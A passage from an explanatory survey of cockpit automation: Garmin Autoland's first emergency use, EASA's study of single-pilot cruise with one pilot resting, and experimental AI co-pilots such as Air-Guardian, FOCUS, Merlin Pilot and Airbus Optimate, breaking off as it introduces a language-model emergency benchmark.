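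Even if the pilots had radioed and sounded well, a controller could not have safely assumed they were fit to fly, because lack of oxygen can make people feel confident while their judgement is failing. The override has the same problem, since an impaired pilot can still press the disconnect button.

### Whether the crew should have taken over

The operator's reasons for leaving Autoland engaged were cloud, mountains, ice, the unexplained loss of pressure and the system's "all-or-nothing" design. US regulations let a pilot in command break any rule to the extent an emergency requires. However, the King Air's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that this includes partial incapacitation.

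An earlier accident supports the Colorado crew's caution, since Autoland would already have been flying if their oxygen masks had failed. AVweb's *NTSB Eyes Procedures In King Air Mishap* describes another B200 whose windshield shattered at 27,000 feet. The two pilots released the cabin pressure and then passed out, apparently because the oxygen system had failed. One regained consciousness at 7,000 feet and recovered the badly damaged aircraft. At 25,000 feet, a person without oxygen typically has three to five minutes of useful consciousness, according to BGS's *Autoland in Practice*.

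But the manual had little information about how the system the pilots were supervising might fail. It also left out that Autoland cannot go around (break off a landing and climb away). If a vehicle had strayed onto the runway, the pilots would have had to see it, cancel Autoland and climb away themselves. At 110 knots on a normal 3° approach, an aircraft takes about 20 seconds to descend the last 200 feet.

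Leaving Autoland on at first was sensible. The pilots didn't know why the pressure had gone or whether their oxygen would last, and the system would have protected them if both had passed out. The case for letting it land is weaker. Once the pilots were breathing normally and the aircraft was lower, they could have cancelled Autoland, used the ordinary autopilot and talked to controllers, and either could have pressed the button again if they felt unwell. Two qualified pilots should be able to handle cloud and ice in a working King Air. This judgement could change if the pilots were in worse condition than the operator's statement suggests.

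According to AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?*, pilots were about evenly divided. The Air Current thought the crew would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had been given the information they needed to supervise it. Garmin said it was learning from the event. Obvious improvements would be letting a conscious crew use the radios normally and providing a manual that explains what Autoland can't do.

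### Use since then

The Colorado landing was still the only recorded real-world activation in mid-October 2026, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). By then the system was available on more than 15 models. Nearly 250 of the more than 2,500 equipped aircraft had received it as a retrofit, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*.

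There may have been mistaken activations that pilots cancelled. Garmin called the Colorado landing the first use "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency", which does not rule them out. Garmin should know how many there were, because Autoland reports each activation to the company by satellite.

So Autoland had apparently not yet rescued anyone whose pilot was really incapacitated. One success in one attempt is also very weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only 5% of the time would still have a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Garmin's testing is more informative. By spring 2019, the company had made 800 flights and many more landings with the system in the M600, though with test crews on board and in conditions they had chosen.

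Autoland was designed for emergencies like the one reported in AIN's *NTSB* (2026), in which a passenger safely landed a King Air C90A after the pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest. Few passengers could do the same. Garmin's King Air retrofit covers only the larger 200 and 300 series, not the C90A.

### What Autoland needs in order to work

Franklin (2021) warns in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European regulator EASA, that Autoland may not work if the aircraft has a mechanical fault, has run out of fuel or has something blocking its controls, such as a passenger's feet on the rudder pedals. Autoland also needs Garmin's own avionics and autopilot to be working, so it would not help with the kind of failure that disconnected the autopilot on Flight 447.

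Autoland can land only at airports with a published satellite-based approach. Over an ocean or a remote region, there may be none in range, so the aircraft keeps flying while the system searches for one, climbing if necessary. Autoland avoids bad weather if it receives weather data, and changes its destination if rain or snow there becomes too heavy. Recent software rejects airports that official notices clearly list as closed, but some aircraft have older versions that might choose a closed runway.

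Other aircraft have to keep out of the way, because Autoland can't detect them and doesn't follow the instructions of the onboard collision-warning system. When two aircraft are converging, that system tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. If the aircraft under Autoland doesn't climb or descend as instructed, the other crew may suddenly receive the opposite instruction.

The dependence on satellite navigation is harder to work around. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that if the GPS signal is lost, the aircraft flies straight ahead and doesn't try to land until the signal returns. This is reasonable for a short interruption, but the aircraft could run out of fuel during a long one. A false position that the receiver accepts could be worse, because the system would not wait before trying to land. The radar altimeter would still measure the height above the ground,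 but it can't detect whether that ground is a runway.

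## The European study of one pilot alone in cruise

Garmin Autoland takes over when a pilot unexpectedly can't fly. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a more routine use of automation in long-haul airliners, with one pilot flying alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Onboard systems would do some of the sleeping pilot's work, including checking what the other pilot does.

Very long flights now carry extra pilots, who take turns to rest while two others stay at the controls. A proposal called extended minimum-crew operations would let some of those flights operate with only two pilots, one flying alone in cruise while the other rests. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls throughout. Researchers led by the Dutch and German aerospace centres completed it in June 2025.

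### How the rest period would work

A rest period could begin only if the autopilot was on, there were no significant failures, and no bad weather or airspace problems were expected. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a briefing in which the pilots review the aircraft's condition, the route ahead and what to do in an emergency. One of them then rests for two to two and a half hours, which includes time to wake up, recover and hear a second briefing. If something serious happens, the pilot flying calls the other one back early.

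European rules already allow "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes and then waits 20 minutes before taking control. The wait is there because of sleep inertia, the grogginess and slow thinking that follow waking. Earlier research suggests sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 280 nautical miles in that time.

Single-pilot operations, a more radical proposal, would have only one pilot on board from takeoff to landing. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) conclude in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* that such an airliner would have to be able to fly itself. If its only pilot collapsed just after takeoff, even a short delay in handing control to the automation could cause a crash. When one pilot flies alone only in cruise while the other rests, the autopilot can usually keep the aircraft steady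 until the resting pilot returns.

EASA has certified several small jets for one pilot, including the Cessna Citation 525 and the HondaJet. This doesn't establish that one pilot would be safe enough in an airliner, which carries 10 to 100 times as many passengers and has to meet stricter safety standards.

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

In September 2024, nine crews each flew two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich, for a total of 18 runs. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, report that the captain rested in every run while the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone.

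The captains waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar instead of sleeping, and a researcher brought them back two or three minutes after the first officer called. To represent sleep inertia, the procedure set a 15-minute recovery period starting from the call, during which the captain could watch and be briefed but could not operate anything or take part in decisions.

In one emergency, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew reported dizziness, then unconsciousness, then an improvement, and finally a critical condition that required landing as soon as possible. Meanwhile Lisbon, the obvious place to land, closed because of strong crosswinds.

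The other emergency happened over the North Atlantic, on a flight from Munich to San Francisco. One hydraulic system overheated, so the first officer had to call the captain. Just as the captain sat down, a second hydraulic system lost fluid. The aircraft then had to rely on electrically powered backups and needed a much longer runway.

In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted before the captain was back on duty, although one of the eight seems only to have prepared the new route. Four of these eight first choices later changed.

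In one case, the first officer clearly made a mistake, heading for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and discovered it while explaining the decision to the captain. In another crew, a captain who was already back on duty also chose Lisbon at first, so having two pilots doesn't always prevent this mistake.

The other three changes followed the hydraulic failures. One crew switched from Prestwick in Scotland to Shannon in Ireland, and two switched to London, one from Prestwick and one from Keflavik in Iceland. The crews that chose London had calculated that they needed a runway of more than 3,400 m, but they had left out the thrust reversers, which still worked. Flying to London took about an hour longer, although a message told them to land as soon as possible. It was therefore not clearly an improvement, though Niedermeier and Buch count all four changes as corrections.

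Waiting for the captain also took one aircraft farther from the airports in Britain, because the first officer kept flying towards Iceland until the recovery period ended. Several first officers felt that a diversion was the captain's decision, and captains said they would always want to be involved because they are responsible for the flight.

Another first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because a second alarm sounded. The first officer blamed the high workload.

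### Workload and the 15-minute rule

After each run, the pilots rated their workload from 0 to 10. The table gives the first officers' ratings for mental demand.

| Emergency | Until the captain was back on duty: median (range) | Afterwards: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick passenger | 3.0 (1–8.5) | 4.0 (0–8.2) |
| Hydraulic failures | 7.9 (0–10) | 6.8 (0–10) |

Most first officers found the medical emergency manageable, but two gave the hydraulic failures the maximum rating. Ratings for the medical emergency rose after the captain's return because some first officers called the captain early, so the hardest part came when both pilots were on duty. One of them rated the mental demand at 2 before the captain's return and 8 afterwards.

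The ratings probably understate the load on a pilot who is truly alone, because many captains started helping before the 15 minutes were up. Five of the nine did so in the medical emergency and six in the hydraulic one. They calculated landing distances, entered data or helped make decisions. Pilots called the fixed waiting period artificial, and some said adrenaline would wake them faster.

That is a problem for any procedure that relies on such a wait. A captain who has just woken to an emergency will want to help, and Zon and Roelen warn that people judge their own sleep inertia poorly. Strictly enforcing the wait would leave the first officer without help, but a captain allowed to step in early could still be groggy and overrule a correct decision.

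Deciding when to wake a colleague is also hard. In the medical emergency, four first officers called the captain after the first or second report from the cabin, while five waited until a doctor aboard asked for an immediate landing. Pilots said that on a real flight they would worry about waking a captain for nothing. They also feared that airlines might one day plan flights that could legally reach their destination only if every rest period went ahead as planned, so that waking a colleague could force the flight to land short of its destination.

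Niedermeier and Buch warn that testing nine crews can reveal hazards but not how probable they are. The experiment had no comparison group with both pilots present from the start, so it can't show how many of these mistakes an ordinary crew would have made. The captains had been awake the whole time, which probably made their return easier. The A350 also kept its autopilot after losing both hydraulic systems, and several pilots said the same failures would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

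### Sleep and fatigue in an A320 simulator

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a separate experiment in which pilots could sleep. The researchers planned to test ten crews twice each but could recruit only five, for one visit each. The crews arrived at a simulator in Braunschweig at 3 am after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. This time the captain flew while the first officer slept in the cockpit with electrodes attached to the face.

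Two crews completed the full rest period of two and a half hours. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. The two crews with a full rest period faced the same fire about 40 minutes after their rest ended.

| Action | After a full rest period (2 crews) | After an interrupted one (3 crews) |
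|---|---|---|
| Thrust reduced to idle | 0.9 min | 0.5 min |
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Fire warning cleared from the display | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

The times are averages, measured from the start of the fire. Fischer and colleagues found no discernible difference in how quickly crews pressed the fire button and released the extinguishers. The gap in the last row comes mostly from one crew that took 11 minutes to clear the warning, a task that isn't urgent.

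This null result is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. With so few crews, the researchers ran no significance tests, and only a very large effect would have stood out. The times were also measured for the whole crew, so a capable captain could make up for a first officer's poor performance. In one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer felt unfit to act after waking, and the captain did both pilots' tasks and checked his own actions as best he could.

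The test was also fairly easy for the woken pilots. The two with sleep recordings both woke from the lightest stage of sleep. Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon reviewed the research and found evidence that waking from deeper sleep, or after sleep loss, can make sleep inertia worse. They call applying the existing findings to pilots' performance "hypothetical" because many of the studies used questionnaires or cognitive tests that nobody has replicated.

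More worryingly, four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone. The two who flew the whole period gave sleepiness ratings averaging at least 8 out of 9 for much of it, and both said they were bored. Several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Their first officers slept for an average of 99 minutes. Afterwards, one first officer was clearly less tired than the captain, but the other was just as tired.

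Some of this fatigue came from the experiment, because the captains had slept little and were not allowed coffee or snacks. But they also moved less and called the cabin less often to avoid waking their colleague, and pilots could do the same on a real flight. A rest period may therefore make one pilot more tired while the other recovers.

### Detecting an incapacitated pilot

If the pilot flying becomes incapacitated, the aircraft has to detect it, stay under control and wake the other pilot. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2004 source for a medical incapacitation rate of up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite the same source for a rate one tenth as high, so one of the two figures must be an error. At the higher rate, the pilot flying would become incapacitated in about one in 900,000 rest periods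 of two and a half hours.

Milder impairment is probably much more common. In a survey for the study, about 4,200 pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague roughly twice per 1,000 flight hours, which would be one in 200 rest periods. This figure is very rough because the survey didn't define the term and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. But it suggests that a monitor that only detects a collapsed pilot would miss most cases of impairment.

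In a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation in two-pilot crews, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen treat this as the standard a replacement for the second pilot would have to match. A colleague can also notice pale skin or an illogical action and ask what is wrong.

None of the available technologies does all this:

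- **Heart sensors** worn on the chest are the most accurate but are uncomfortable, and even talking can disturb the signal. Wrist sensors are less intrusive and less accurate.
- **Eye trackers** can pick up drowsiness, but sunglasses, changing light and head movements interfere with them.
- **Brain sensors** can distinguish concentration from sleep, but pilots would have to wear electrodes.
- **Activity monitors** raise an alert when nobody has touched the controls for a set time. Boeing already offers one. During a quiet cruise, however, a healthy pilot may have nothing to do for long periods.

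Making the monitoring system less sensitive reduces nuisance alarms but delays real ones. Roelen, Simons and colleagues say that a pilot may have been asleep or dead for several minutes before some algorithms can reliably detect it. They suggest that AI could improve the algorithms, but developers would have to build them specifically for pilots. European privacy law may also restrict the use of medical data, and pilots may refuse to be monitored.

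A simpler option is to have cabin crew check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot became incapacitated at a random moment, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times as long as a colleague took to notice in the 1971 experiment. Cabin crew might also miss subtle signs, and cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

If the pilot collapses completely during a calm cruise, a delay of several minutes might be tolerable because the autopilot keeps flying the aircraft. A pilot who is impaired but still making decisions could be more dangerous and is harder to detect.

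### Fifteen seconds to put on a mask

A sudden loss of cabin pressure threatens both pilots at once, so it is a common-cause failure. After a rapid decompression at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The pilot flying is awake and has a mask within reach, but the resting pilot has to wake up, realise what is happening and put on a mask, possibly in the dark and while groggy. Zon and Roelen say it is unclear whether 15 seconds is enough.

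The study assumes that the aircraft would begin an emergency descent automatically, as the King Air did over Colorado. The descent would protect both pilots if it worked, but the pilot flying would have to check it alone. If neither pilot got a mask on in time, the automation would have to keep the aircraft safe until one of them recovered.

A toilet break could also leave the aircraft without an alert pilot at the controls. The pilot flying has to stay strapped in throughout the other pilot's rest period, but healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average. A pilot who can't wait would have to leave the controls or wake the other pilot, who might still be groggy while the first was away.

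### Replacing the second pilot's checks

A pilot may repeat a controller's heading correctly over the radio but enter a different one into the autopilot. A colleague who heard the instruction can spot the difference. Sending instructions as text would help, but not every region has that service.

Software can do some of this work. It could compare an entered heading with the one in a text message, or block a pilot from shutting down the wrong engine. Pilots in the A350 experiment also wanted a system that suggests airports after checking the weather and runway length. Such a system might have caught the Lisbon mistake. Crews in the simulator had to enter the hydraulic failure into the landing calculator by hand, and transferring it automatically would remove one opportunity for error.

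A pilot's judgement is harder to check. Software can check whether a runway is long enough, but it may be unable to assess whether a longer flight is worth the risk for a passenger whose condition keeps changing. It could also make the same mistake as the pilot if both relied on the same false satellite position.

Some first officers in the A350 experiment compensated by reading checklists aloud and explaining the problem to themselves. This may catch slips, but people who check their own work can repeat the assumption that caused the error. Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that fully replaces the second pilot's checks. Replacing those checks seems a more basic problem than detecting a collapsed pilot, because useful checks require an independent understanding of the situation.

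### Why the study could not show equivalent safety

Zon and Roelen conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The main obstacles are fatigue, sleep inertia, missing cross-checks, toilet breaks and the difficulty of detecting incapacitation.

This finding reflects missing evidence and doesn't prove that the proposal would cause more accidents. EASA required the proposed flights to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights, so the proposal's supporters had to show that each lost safeguard had an adequate replacement. They gave the researchers little to assess. Manufacturers said their aircraft would monitor the pilot but didn't explain how the system would work or what it could detect. They also gave no details of the systems that would help a returning pilot catch up.

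The researchers therefore tested existing cockpits with procedures they had written themselves. A cockpit designed for one pilot might perform better, and EASA explicitly limits its conclusion to current designs. But nobody outside the manufacturers could examine how their systems performed, so the manufacturers can hardly expect credit for them.

### The dispute over one-pilot airliners

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that new systems, procedures and training could make up for the absent pilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list the aims that Airbus set out in 2022, which include managing drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload, helping with failures, making the aircraft more resilient and allowing a safe toilet break.

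Fatigue is also an argument for letting one pilot rest during cruise. Many pilots in the study's survey said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. A planned rest, with a briefing and a monitor, might be safer than two exhausted pilots dozing off. Zon and Roelen agree that pilots would have more opportunities to sleep, but they couldn't say whether crews would be less tired overall.

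The savings are uncertain too. Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit because they assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. Airlines would need those limits changed to fly longer routes with fewer pilots, which is what worried pilots in the A350 experiment.

The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, argued in *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations* (2019) that the risks outweigh the benefits. European and international pilots' associations have also campaigned to keep two pilots at the controls.

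Accident data from the 1980s support the unions' position on flights with only one pilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US records of 32 pilot incapacitations on charter and similar flights, which led to 32 deaths, all of them in single-pilot operations. Over the same decade, scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The two groups of flights differed in other ways, and the records may omit solo pilots who recovered. The data are also less relevant to the cruise proposal, in which a second pilot is aboard but asleep.

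The subject was sensitive enough to affect how the researchers communicated. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, reports that manufacturers and pilots' associations took part in consultations, but EASA decided against presenting the project at public events. Twenty-eight people attended the final event, which was restricted.

### NASA's comparison of crew sizes

NASA and the FAA made the direct comparison that the A350 experiment lacked. *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulator study in which airline pilots flew in two-pilot crews, in reduced crews and alone, on both normal flights and flights with system failures.

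Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and they rated safety and their own performance significantly lower. Pilots still overcame the failures with every crew size. This shows that one trained pilot can often handle a serious failure in an existing cockpit, but has less capacity left if something else goes wrong. A simulator study of this kind is far too small to compare the risk of rare accidents.

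### The regulatory position

European rules require two pilots on all commercial jet flights and on other commercial flights in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. US airline rules also require at least two.

After the study, EASA said it would not explore either proposal again until cockpit technology had developed further. Its rulemaking now focuses on a "Smart Cockpit" for ordinary two-pilot crews, which would reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness. The technology might become a basis for flying with fewer pilots, but only if it proves its benefit with two-pilot crews first. This order makes sense, because a second pilot can catch the monitor's failures while airlines collect data on how often it misses a problem or raises a false alarm.

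In the United States, the FAA has withdrawn an exemption that allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that otherwise require two. The decision is more relevant to single-pilot operations than to the proposal for one pilot to sleep during the cruise, because under that proposal a second pilot is still aboard and can be woken.

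## Experimental AI co-pilots: attention tracking, automated flying and emergency checklists

Manufacturers told the European researchers little about the systems that would replace a sleeping pilot's checks. Research prototypes give a better idea of what such systems can do. An AI co-pilot learns its task from examples, such as recorded flights or radio calls, so engineers don't have to write a rule for every case. The experimental systems below range in authority from drawing a box around an instrument to taking over the steering.

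### Air-Guardian: taking over when attention differs

Air-Guardian, an AI co-pilot built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares where a pilot is looking with the part of the scene that most influences a neural network flying in parallel. If the two are too far apart, the network takes control. Yin, Chahine and colleagues describe how they built it in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (2022).

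The researchers trained the network on two hours of expert flying, so that it learned to give similar commands for similar views. An eye tracker follows the pilot's gaze. For the network, an algorithm calculates a saliency map, in which the brightness of each pixel shows how strongly that part of the image influenced the command. The system then reduces the map to a single point:

*attention centre = sum of (brightness × position) ÷ sum of brightness*

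Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next waypoint is at position 80 across the screen with a brightness of 3, and a canyon wall is at position 20 with a brightness of 1. The centre is then (3 × 80 + 1 × 20) ÷ 4 = 65. A pilot looking at position 30 is 35 away, so a threshold of 25 would trigger an intervention. (The paper prints the inequality in this rule the wrong way round, but its text and experiments follow the version given here.)

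A second formula decides which command reaches the aircraft. It looks for the command with the lowest cost:

*cost = a × (applied command − pilot's command)² + I × b × (applied command − guardian's command)²*

*I* is 1 during an intervention and 0 otherwise, while *a* and *b* set how much weight each side gets. For one control at one moment, the solution is a weighted average:

*applied command = (a × pilot's command + I × b × guardian's command) ÷ (a + I × b)*

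If the pilot commands a 20° bank to the left with a weight of 1, and the guardian commands 10° to the right with a weight of 4, the aircraft banks 4° to the right. Without an intervention, it follows the pilot's command. The full version plans several steps ahead. In the simulator tests, the guardian's command completely replaced the pilot's during an intervention.

Six people each flew a simulated aircraft through a canyon 10 times with the guardian and 10 times without it. They collided with something on 23% of flights with it and 46% without it. Yin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0004 for the difference. A simple comparison of the approximate counts, 14 collisions in 60 flights and 28 in 60, gives a p-value of roughly 0.007. That is weaker evidence, but the difference is still unlikely to be due to chance.

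The researchers also had six people fly a real quadrotor drone towards a red camping chair, eight times with the guardian and eight times without. The guardian reduced the drone's average top speed by 29% and its greatest distance from the straight-line path by 17%, although the second result was of borderline statistical significance. These tests first used the saliency map of a network trained to imitate one pilot, rather than the pilot's gaze. The team then tried eye tracking outdoors too.

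### Whether a difference in attention shows a mistake

Tracking a pilot's eyes may reveal a problem before the aircraft's behavior does. MIT News' *AI co-pilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* contrasts this approach with systems that intervene only once a safety limit is breached. A distracted pilot could get help while there is still time to correct the flight path gently.

But a pilot can look at the right thing and still misjudge it, or look elsewhere for a good reason. The co-pilot uses a type of network whose saliency map has one clear bright spot at the next waypoint, so a pilot who looks away from the waypoint to check a rock wall could trigger a takeover. The averaging can also put the attention centre in empty space. With two equally bright obstacles at positions 20 and 80, the centre falls at 50, where there is no obstacle.

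Safe flying is also much more common than dangerous flying, so even a fairly good signal can produce mostly nuisance activations. Suppose pilots are making a dangerous mistake 1% of the time, and that their attention differs from the network's during 80% of those mistakes but also during 10% of safe flying:

*share of interventions that were needed = (0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7%*

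The opposite error is also possible. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee safety when the pilot's attention matches the network's, because in that case it doesn't check how the pilot is using the controls.

The canyon experiment doesn't show that the benefit came from tracking attention. The researchers chose participants with no training for the task because the guardian was no better than a professional pilot. Giving a novice's controls to a better flyer at random moments might also have prevented collisions. Testing this would have required one group with random takeovers and another with the guardian flying alone.

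Monitoring the aircraft gives more direct evidence of danger than tracking the pilot's attention. The safety filter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* calculates how close an F-16 is to its limits, without using data on where the pilot is looking. It completed all 14 of its flight-test points in September 2024, including some in which pilots tried to force the aircraft past those limits. Attention tracking could still provide an early warning, but the decision to take control would depend on a check of the flight path.

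Air-Guardian dates from 2022 and 2023, and its method has remained uncommon. *Fast Human Attention Prediction for Fixation-guided Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, a 2026 robotics paper, calls the work that builds human attention into robots "a niche set". Later cockpit projects have responded more gradually to signs of inattention. In the European project DARWIN, pilots of a Pipistrel Panthera light aircraft acted out drowsiness and incapacitation. According to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*, the system responded to drowsiness by issuing several levels of alert and taking over some of the pilot's tasks. It started an automatic landing only for incapacitation.

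### FOCUS: drawing the pilot's eyes to an instrument

An eye tracker can also support an assistant that does not operate the flight controls. The EU-funded HAIKU project developed prototype AI assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers. One of them, FOCUS, is meant to help a pilot flying alone recover from a startle. A startle usually disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025).

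FOCUS keeps a score for each important instrument. The score falls when the pilot hasn't looked at the instrument for a while, and it also depends on how much the reading matters and how fast it is changing. When the score drops too low, a coloured box appears around the instrument until the pilot looks at it. FOCUS also brightens and dims a green light in a ten-second cycle to pace the pilot's breathing, and taps the pilot's wrist at a calm 60 beats per minute.

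In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues (2024) tested the prototype with five professional pilots in an A320 simulator. Each pilot was flying alone on final approach when lightning struck with a loud bang and a flash, and the automation disconnected. The pilots rated their startle at 7.0 out of 10 on average. Three of them also flew a takeoff in which loose cargo shifted and pushed the nose up.

The boxes were the most popular part. One pilot had missed a change in speed and was glad of the reminder. Another had planned to check the same readings anyway but thought the boxes saved time. But the eye tracker repeatedly failed to register that pilots were looking at the heading and at their alignment with the runway. Red boxes stayed around both, and pilots found the growing number of boxes overwhelming. An assistant that wrongly detects inattention can add to a pilot's workload even when it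 has no control over the aircraft.

Some pilots found it hard to follow the breathing light while handling the failures, and none noticed the tapping. The pilots also ignored the tablet that displayed their heart rate and explained what FOCUS was doing. They had little attention to spare, so an explanation on a separate screen is unlikely to help during the first moments of an emergency.

The pilots generally welcomed FOCUS but were unsure whether it reduced the effects of startle. The study can't show whether it did, because it had only five participants and no comparison flights without FOCUS. The researchers had not yet built automatic detection, so an experimenter decided when a pilot was startled and switched the help on. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) reports a machine-learning classifier that distinguished startle from surprise with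 85.7% accuracy, but detecting a rare startle during hours of ordinary flying is harder.

Another HAIKU assistant helps a crew choose a new route or airport when the weather worsens or the destination closes. Dos Reis, Letouze and colleagues (2024) presented it as work in progress. It weighs factors such as runway length, remaining fuel and passengers' connections, and the crew can negotiate with it before deciding. This is close to what pilots in the A350 experiment asked for. Showing why it prefers one airport would be the hard part, since a crew that can't see the reason has to trust the advice blindly or work out the answer themselves.

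CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a larger trial in autumn 2025, in which 21 commercial pilots in a simulator used AIR-DA, a cockpit assistant developed by Collins Aerospace with Boeing. The study examined how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it, and how it affects their workload and awareness.

### Merlin Pilot: flying what the controller says

Merlin Pilot is meant to do much more than FOCUS. The Boston company Merlin Labs is developing it to fly existing aircraft and talk to air traffic control. The company has been testing it in New Zealand since 2024 on a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop.

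According to AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (2026), Merlin's communication system interprets a controller's spoken instruction, generates a reply, and converts any heading, altitude or speed into a command. The flight control computer then directs the aircraft's path. The language processing uses machine learning.

A reporter flew with the system in 2026 and described the flight in an article carried by KEYT, a US television station. A mock controller gave instructions, and a computerised female voice answered over the radio. The test pilot, who was not touching the controls, said "Authorize", and the aircraft began turning to its new course.

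The spoken authorisation lets the pilot veto the system's action before the aircraft moves. This check works only if the pilot has listened to the controller and compared the instruction with what the system is about to do. A pilot who has heard hundreds of correct replies may start authorising them by habit, which is the monitoring problem Bainbridge described.

The controller can also catch a wrong heading when the system reads it back over the radio. A system that uses one interpretation for both the readback and the flight command should be less likely than a human pilot to read back one heading and fly another. If it mishears the heading, the error will appear in the readback as well as the command.

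Speech recognition has to be extremely accurate for this job. On a flight with 30 instructions, a system that interprets 99% of them correctly would still make at least one mistake about a quarter of the time:

*chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%*

At 99.99% accuracy, the chance falls to 0.3%. Real radio traffic also includes overlapping calls, poor reception and unusual requests, so a demonstration with a mock controller provides little evidence of accuracy in a busy area.

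The regulator's reviews are stronger evidence than the demonstration. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority has accepted the testing evidence for the flight control computer and the communication system, which leaves both one stage short of final compliance. The authority has also settled how Merlin must prove that its learned language processing is safe. The approval doesn't yet cover the whole system.

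The company Merlin says it completed 25 test flights in Alaska, with a safety pilot on board, under a $1 million contract with the FAA. According to *Merlin to Bring Military Autonomy Platform to Commercial Air Cargo*, it also reports hundreds of flights on several types of aircraft and, in April 2026, its first fully automated takeoffs. The article adds that the system monitors the pilot's attention and fatigue, and that a human can take back control. These figures don't show how often the safety pilot had to step in, which would be the most useful measure of how well the system flies.

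Merlin eventually plans to fly passengers without a pilot. In Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot-free passenger flights* (2026), the company says, "The limiter isn't tech, it's certification and trust". Technology and certification are hard to separate, since a company gets certified by showing that its technology works reliably enough.

### Optimate: AI-assisted taxiing

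Automation is easier to introduce in taxiing because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop. But stopping is not always safe, since the aircraft may be on a runway that another is about to use. Airbus studied the problem in a three-year project called Optimate.

The tests began on an electric truck fitted with an A350 cockpit. FlightGlobal reports that it carried cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Machine learning helped combine the data. The truck had its own call sign at Toulouse airport, where it moved among normal traffic in coordination with controllers. It simulated leaving a gate and taxied automatically. Airbus planned to try automated taxiing with an A350-1000 test aircraft in late 2024, according to its article *Meet Optimate, an extra pair of eyes and ears for pilots* (2024).

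Airbus' *Computer vision, automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) lists functions for avoiding collisions and preventing an aircraft from entering a runway by mistake. The project also included a virtual assistant that interprets controllers' clearances. Airbus planned to end the project with an automated gate-to-gate trip in an A350.

Comoglio (2026), in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, reports that the Optimate project ended after 500 hours of testing on the tarmac. That is useful experience, but too little to show that the system is reliable. Even if it made no dangerous mistakes in that time, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as one in 167 hours (at 95% confidence). Ground tests also provide little evidence of how automation would perform in the air.

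The same cameras could help with landing. Airbus is developing software that recognises a runway in video and uses it to calculate the aircraft's position, without satellites or ground equipment. This would provide an independent way to detect a false satellite position, though Airbus describes the software as research that is far from certification.

### AeroCopilotBench: language models in an emergency

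Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could in principle help with almost any emergency a pilot can describe. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The models acted as pilot monitoring while an imaginary captain flew the aircraft. The captain gave an opening instruction but didn't intervene afterwards.

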